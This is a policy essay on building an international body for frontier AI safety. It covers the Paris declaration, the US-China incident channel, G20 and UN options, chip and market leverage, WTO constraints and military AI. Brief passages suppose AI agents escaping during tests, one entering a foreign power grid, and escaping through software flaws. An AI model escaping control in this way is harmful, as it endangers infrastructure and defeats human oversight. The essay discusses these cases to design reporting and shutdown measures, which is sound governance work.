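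- They will ensure compliance with the safety standards of national authorities. Developers will also have a way to shut down their models, including during training and internal use.
- They will share information about serious incidents, work towards classifying them in the same way, and protect whistleblowers.

The second commitment covers unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. However, it relies on standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so it adds little in a country without such standards.

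Much of the rest is optional. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which is weaker than the September request for an institution. They set no deadlines and appointed nobody to check whether they keep their promises. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement, and also notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The complaint is fair, though the promise to publish results in a standard format is specific enough for outsiders to check.

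The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, so the list may have changed as governments confirmed their signatures. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Companies can evidently go further than their home government, since OpenAI and Anthropic have now promised foreign governments things that no American federal law requires.

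### What Washington says

The Trump administration has opposed international AI governance since well before these declarations. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation, and it told officials to counter Chinese influence in them. That September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected international bodies' attempts to assert centralised control over AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump again opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

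Yet the same administration proposed the warning system with China. Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the two sides kept chip export limits out of the talks, and China did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

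Trump and Xi agreed to it within the week and also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the texts the two governments published. They are nearly identical, but the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI, although the White House had said that both sides agreed to use Trump's term. If the two governments can't agree on what to call the technology, they may also find it hard to define an incident.

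Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the U.S.-China channel, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

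Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

The administration therefore seems willing to exchange information with a rival as long as nobody can tell American companies what to do. It might accept a forum that shared warnings and test methods, but it would not accept one that certified national regulation. In the hospital case, the channel might let Washington tell Beijing about a dangerous American model, but the hospital's government would hear nothing unless it had a similar arrangement.

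### What Beijing says

China has been much more positive about international organisations. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and the government suggested the city as its headquarters. Li argued that a few countries and companies might otherwise keep AI to themselves. At the same conference a year later, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. At the Shenzhen summit, he urged China and the United States to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

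But the organisation is mainly meant to help countries develop and use AI, and supporting it does not commit China to letting foreigners examine its regulators. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China asked governments to respect one another's sovereignty and opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back. The long dispute over American inspections of Chinese auditors suggests that China would resist outside reviews unless it stood to lose something valuable by refusing.

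China could also use its organisation as an alternative to the Venice body. The 29 countries that signed up in July might then adopt one set of test methods while the Network's members used another. To avoid this, the two organisations could start by agreeing on a common incident form that neither would have to regard as the other's.

### The United Nations and the G20

The UN already has two AI bodies, whose details the General Assembly agreed on in August 2025. One is a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence. The other is an annual dialogue among governments, which first met in July 2026. Every country can speak in the dialogue, but it produces a summary by the chairs rather than decisions. The Assembly appointed the scientists in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel was able to start without American support, though it may struggle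 to get information from American companies.

The Security Council also discussed AI on 23 September 2026. Its resolutions can bind all UN members, so in theory it could order them to report dangerous incidents. But the United States and China can each veto such a resolution, and neither is likely to let the Council regulate its companies.

Britain has a more promising opportunity in its 2027 presidency of the G20, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to use to broker a global AI agreement. After the Paris meeting, the British government said it would bring international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20's members include the United States, China, India, Japan and South Korea. The G20 also set a precedent for founding a body of regulators without a treaty when it created the Financial Stability Board in 2009.

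In 2009, though, G20 members had just been through a financial crisis that cost all of them a lot of money. The break-ins of 2026 were alarming but did much less damage. G20 leaders also decide by consensus, so Trump could block an agreement he disliked. Burnham could aim for a working group on incident reports, which would fit what the United States has already accepted with China. Willing members could then add peer reviews.

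### Who should be in the room?

Governments could start the body with the few countries that host frontier developers, with a larger coalition without the two leading AI countries, or with every UN member.

| Membership | Speed | Legitimacy | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small club of frontier states | Fast if the United States and China agree, otherwise none | Low, because most affected countries have no vote | High, because members can regulate the developers directly |
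| Coalition without the two leaders | Fairly fast, since many governments have signed similar texts | Moderate, if any country can join | Moderate, mainly through members' markets |
| Universal UN body | Slow | High, though large powers may ignore it | Low unless the leading states cooperate |

Trump and Xi agreed on their channel five days after Bessent described it to reporters. By contrast, UN members decided in September 2024 to create the AI dialogue and the scientific panel, and the first dialogue took place 22 months later. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the channel had few details and the UN had to consult 193 members, but a warning system that takes two years to negotiate would miss several generations of models.

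A small club would have the most influence over developers because its members could change the laws those companies follow at home, but it would also have the least reason to be strict. The United States and China, for example, might agree to warn each other about models that threaten their own security and ignore the ones that mostly harm other countries.

The coalition could start soonest because it needs no one's permission. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea would give it skilled testers and a large market, although South Korea has signed neither declaration. It could inspect Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, but to inspect OpenAI and Anthropic it would need their voluntary cooperation or the threat of keeping their products out of its market. The Basel Committee and the aviation system never had to work this way because the United States was a founding member of both.

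A coalition would probably be the most practical start, provided it published its entry requirements and let the United States and China attend technical meetings as observers. American and Chinese specialists might be more useful to it than either government's formal signature.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries will never host a frontier AI developer, but their hospitals and banks will use frontier models. In its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, a UN advisory group examined seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN. It found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none of them, and only seven belonged to all.

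These countries have three good reasons to want to join. They bear some of the risk but have no say in how companies manage it. Their conditions also differ from those in which developers test their models. When the Network tested models in ten languages, for example, automated judges were less reliable in some of them. Finally, Thailand received notice of the OpenAI case second-hand, which suggests that a small country can't get answers from a large developer on its own.

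States that are behind in AI worry that safety rules might keep them there. India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that it permanently divided countries into two classes. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them, and in return the others promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and work towards disarmament. A licensing system that let existing American and Chinese AI developers continue but made it very hard for newcomers to start would invite the same objection.

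The governments behind the September call tried to address this by saying that oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. A new body could act on that promise by reserving places on its test teams for countries without AI developers and paying for their staff. If Kenya's evaluators helped design a test for Swahili-speaking hospitals, Kenya would gain expertise and the developer would learn about faults it might otherwise miss.

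### Help as an inducement

Shared test results are the cheapest benefit to offer. Suppose that companies release 12 frontier models a year and a thorough test of each costs $2 million (both invented figures). A country that tested every model itself would spend $24 million, more than twice the annual budget of the American testing centre. Twenty members that divided the work equally would spend $1.2 million each.

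A country could stay out, let others pay, and still read the results. To discourage this, the body could publish a short version for everyone and give only members the full report, with the methods and the weaknesses. It should still send urgent warnings to every government, because an attack that compromises a hospital in a non-member country could spread to members.

This benefit would matter most to small states and least to the United States, which already has access to most frontier models. Technical help, such as experts to help write a reporting law, might persuade Kenya to join, but China and the United States don't need it. A forum could offer those two countries information about each other's incidents, but they have begun to arrange that privately.

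Public ratings are also cheap, and experience with the FATF's lists and aviation audits suggests that they can change laws. They work best when others act on them. For example, a poor AI rating might lead insurers to charge a country's developers more, or hospitals elsewhere to avoid their products. A large country or bloc that expects no such consequences can ignore a bad grade, as the EU did when the Basel Committee criticised its exemption for derivatives.

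### Closing a market

Making market access conditional would put more pressure on the leaders, but the threat has to be believable. Suppose an American developer makes $3 billion a year in profit from a coalition's members, and complying with the coalition's tests would cost it $200 million, including the cost of the delay. It would rather comply than lose the market.

If the untested model would do an expected $2 billion of damage to the coalition's members but provide their businesses with services worth $10 billion, banning it would leave the members $8 billion worse off. The developer may reasonably guess that they won't carry out the threat.

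A narrower ban can achieve more than a broad one that members wouldn't enforce. In an invented example, the coalition bars the model only from hospitals, power grids and similar places. This prevents $1 billion of the expected damage and costs members $500 million in lost services, so they gain by enforcing it. If the ban would cost the developer $300 million in profit, the developer still does better by spending $200 million on the tests.

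The same reasoning favours judging companies separately from their home countries, as the EU can do with airlines. Members could admit any American developer that accepted an independent audit, even while the United States had no adequate regulator. Developers that had paid for audits might then press Congress to create a regulator whose approval foreign authorities would accept.

### Withholding chips

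Advanced chips are a stronger inducement because so few companies can make them. In November 2025 the United States allowed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. It could add safety conditions, such as reporting large training runs to an AI authority.

Using chips to bring China into a safety agreement would be much harder. The American controls are meant to preserve a lead, so the United States would have to be willing to relax them if China complied. Instead, in the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that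 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own supply. If so, offering more H200s might not persuade Beijing. Access to better chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power, might be more attractive.

A coalition without the United States would have some control over chips too. The Netherlands, which signed both declarations, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Japan makes other essential equipment. Both countries limited exports of this equipment to China in 2023 after American pressure. But they could hardly do the same to the United States, because ASML's machines contain American parts and American companies are important customers and suppliers.

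### The problem with trade law

A government that closes its market to uncertified countries may break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which normally require members to treat similar products from all other members alike. An AI model that a company runs in California for a customer in Belgium probably counts as a service, while a car with AI built into it is a good. Services and goods fall under different WTO agreements, but both agreements limit discrimination between countries.

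Both agreements also allow exceptions, for example to protect human life or health. A dispute over shrimp is the best guide to how broadly these exceptions apply. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim, but ruled that the United States had applied the ban unfairly by requiring other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own and by negotiating seriously with only some of those affected.

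The United States kept the ban but began to accept other programmes that protected turtles about as well, and it offered to negotiate with the countries that had complained. Malaysia challenged the revised ban and lost in 2001.

An AI body could follow the same approach by accepting different national rules that gave similar protection, giving reasons for refusing a certificate and letting a country appeal. It should also invite every state to help write the standards. In a 2012 case about tuna labels, the Appellate Body decided that a standard did not count as international because countries could join the organisation behind it only by invitation. That ruling concerns goods, so it would affect cars more directly than chatbots, but it is another reason to avoid invitation-only membership.

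Governments might also rely on the WTO's national security exception. In 2019 a WTO panel accepted Russia's use of it because of the conflict with Ukraine, but ruled that judges may check whether an emergency exists. A general worry about a neighbour's weak AI regulator would be hard to defend under the exception.

In practice, retaliation is a bigger risk than losing a case at the World Trade Organization. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges, so a losing government can often avoid a final ruling by appealing. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A coalition that restricted American models would have to expect similar threats, and members that depend on American chips or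 military protection might back out first.

### Military AI

Most proposals leave military AI out. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the UN's panel and dialogue cover only civilian AI. Without such exemptions, few major powers would join, because a safety review could reveal what their weapons can do.

The military exemption is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, since a developer can sell the same model to hospitals and to an army. The body could exempt military uses instead of models. Developers would then submit any model the public can buy to the usual tests, and inspectors would not ask what the army does with it. A model built only for the military would remain outside the system, even though it might be better at hacking hospitals than any commercial model.

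For those models, direct agreements between governments are the more likely route. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. This went further than a November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new arrangement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It would also be very difficult to verify, since even a human who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine is technically involved.

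The incident channel could be more useful here than a forum of civilian regulators, because Bessent proposed it for incidents that affect national security. If a military AI agent escaped during a test and entered a foreign power grid, the government running the test would have a strong reason to explain quickly that this was not an attack.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics have plenty of evidence that the United States and China will put rivalry before cooperation. Bessent described cooperation with China while arguing that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who said that the new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington were putting the improvement in relations at risk. If either government thinks that a few months' lead in AI could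 be decisive, it will not slow down at the request of an international body.

Rivals have nevertheless cooperated on narrow dangers. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1972 on how their warships should behave near one another. China and the United States review each other's nuclear safety reports today. These arrangements let the rivals keep competing. They depended on a shared fear of accidents, which the events of 2026 have made more reasonable.

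A communication channel between governments is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular contact between technical staff might be more dependable than an emergency hotline, since officials who speak every month have less reason to treat a call as a political concession.

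The second objection is that governments will keep secrets. They may hide incidents that embarrass their leading companies, and they will certainly hide their best hacking tests. A forum can ask members for less detail. They could report that an agent escaped through a particular kind of software flaw without naming the model or describing how the company trained it. Such limited reports would not expose a government determined to conceal a disaster, although foreign victims and security companies might notice it.

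The third objection is that international institutions are getting weaker. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations. Other governments know that the United States might keep to an AI agreement only until the next election. This is an argument for giving the coalition its own budget, tests and staff, so that it can keep operating if a member leaves.

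Even states that stay may do little. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1993 that most governments try to keep their international promises, and that when they fail, it is usually because the rules are vague or they lack the capacity to comply. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance looks good largely because governments tend to promise only what they would have done anyway. Agreements that require more, they wrote, also need stronger penalties.

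Both arguments apply to AI. Kenya might miss a reporting deadline because it had nobody to write the report, and an expert from another member would help more than a sanction. The United States has the experts, so if it did not report a serious incident, the cause would be a political decision. The Paris signatories will find their promises easy to keep because they can decide for themselves what is appropriate. A duty with a deadline, such as reporting every serious incident to the other members within five days, would be a fairer test of whether states will comply.
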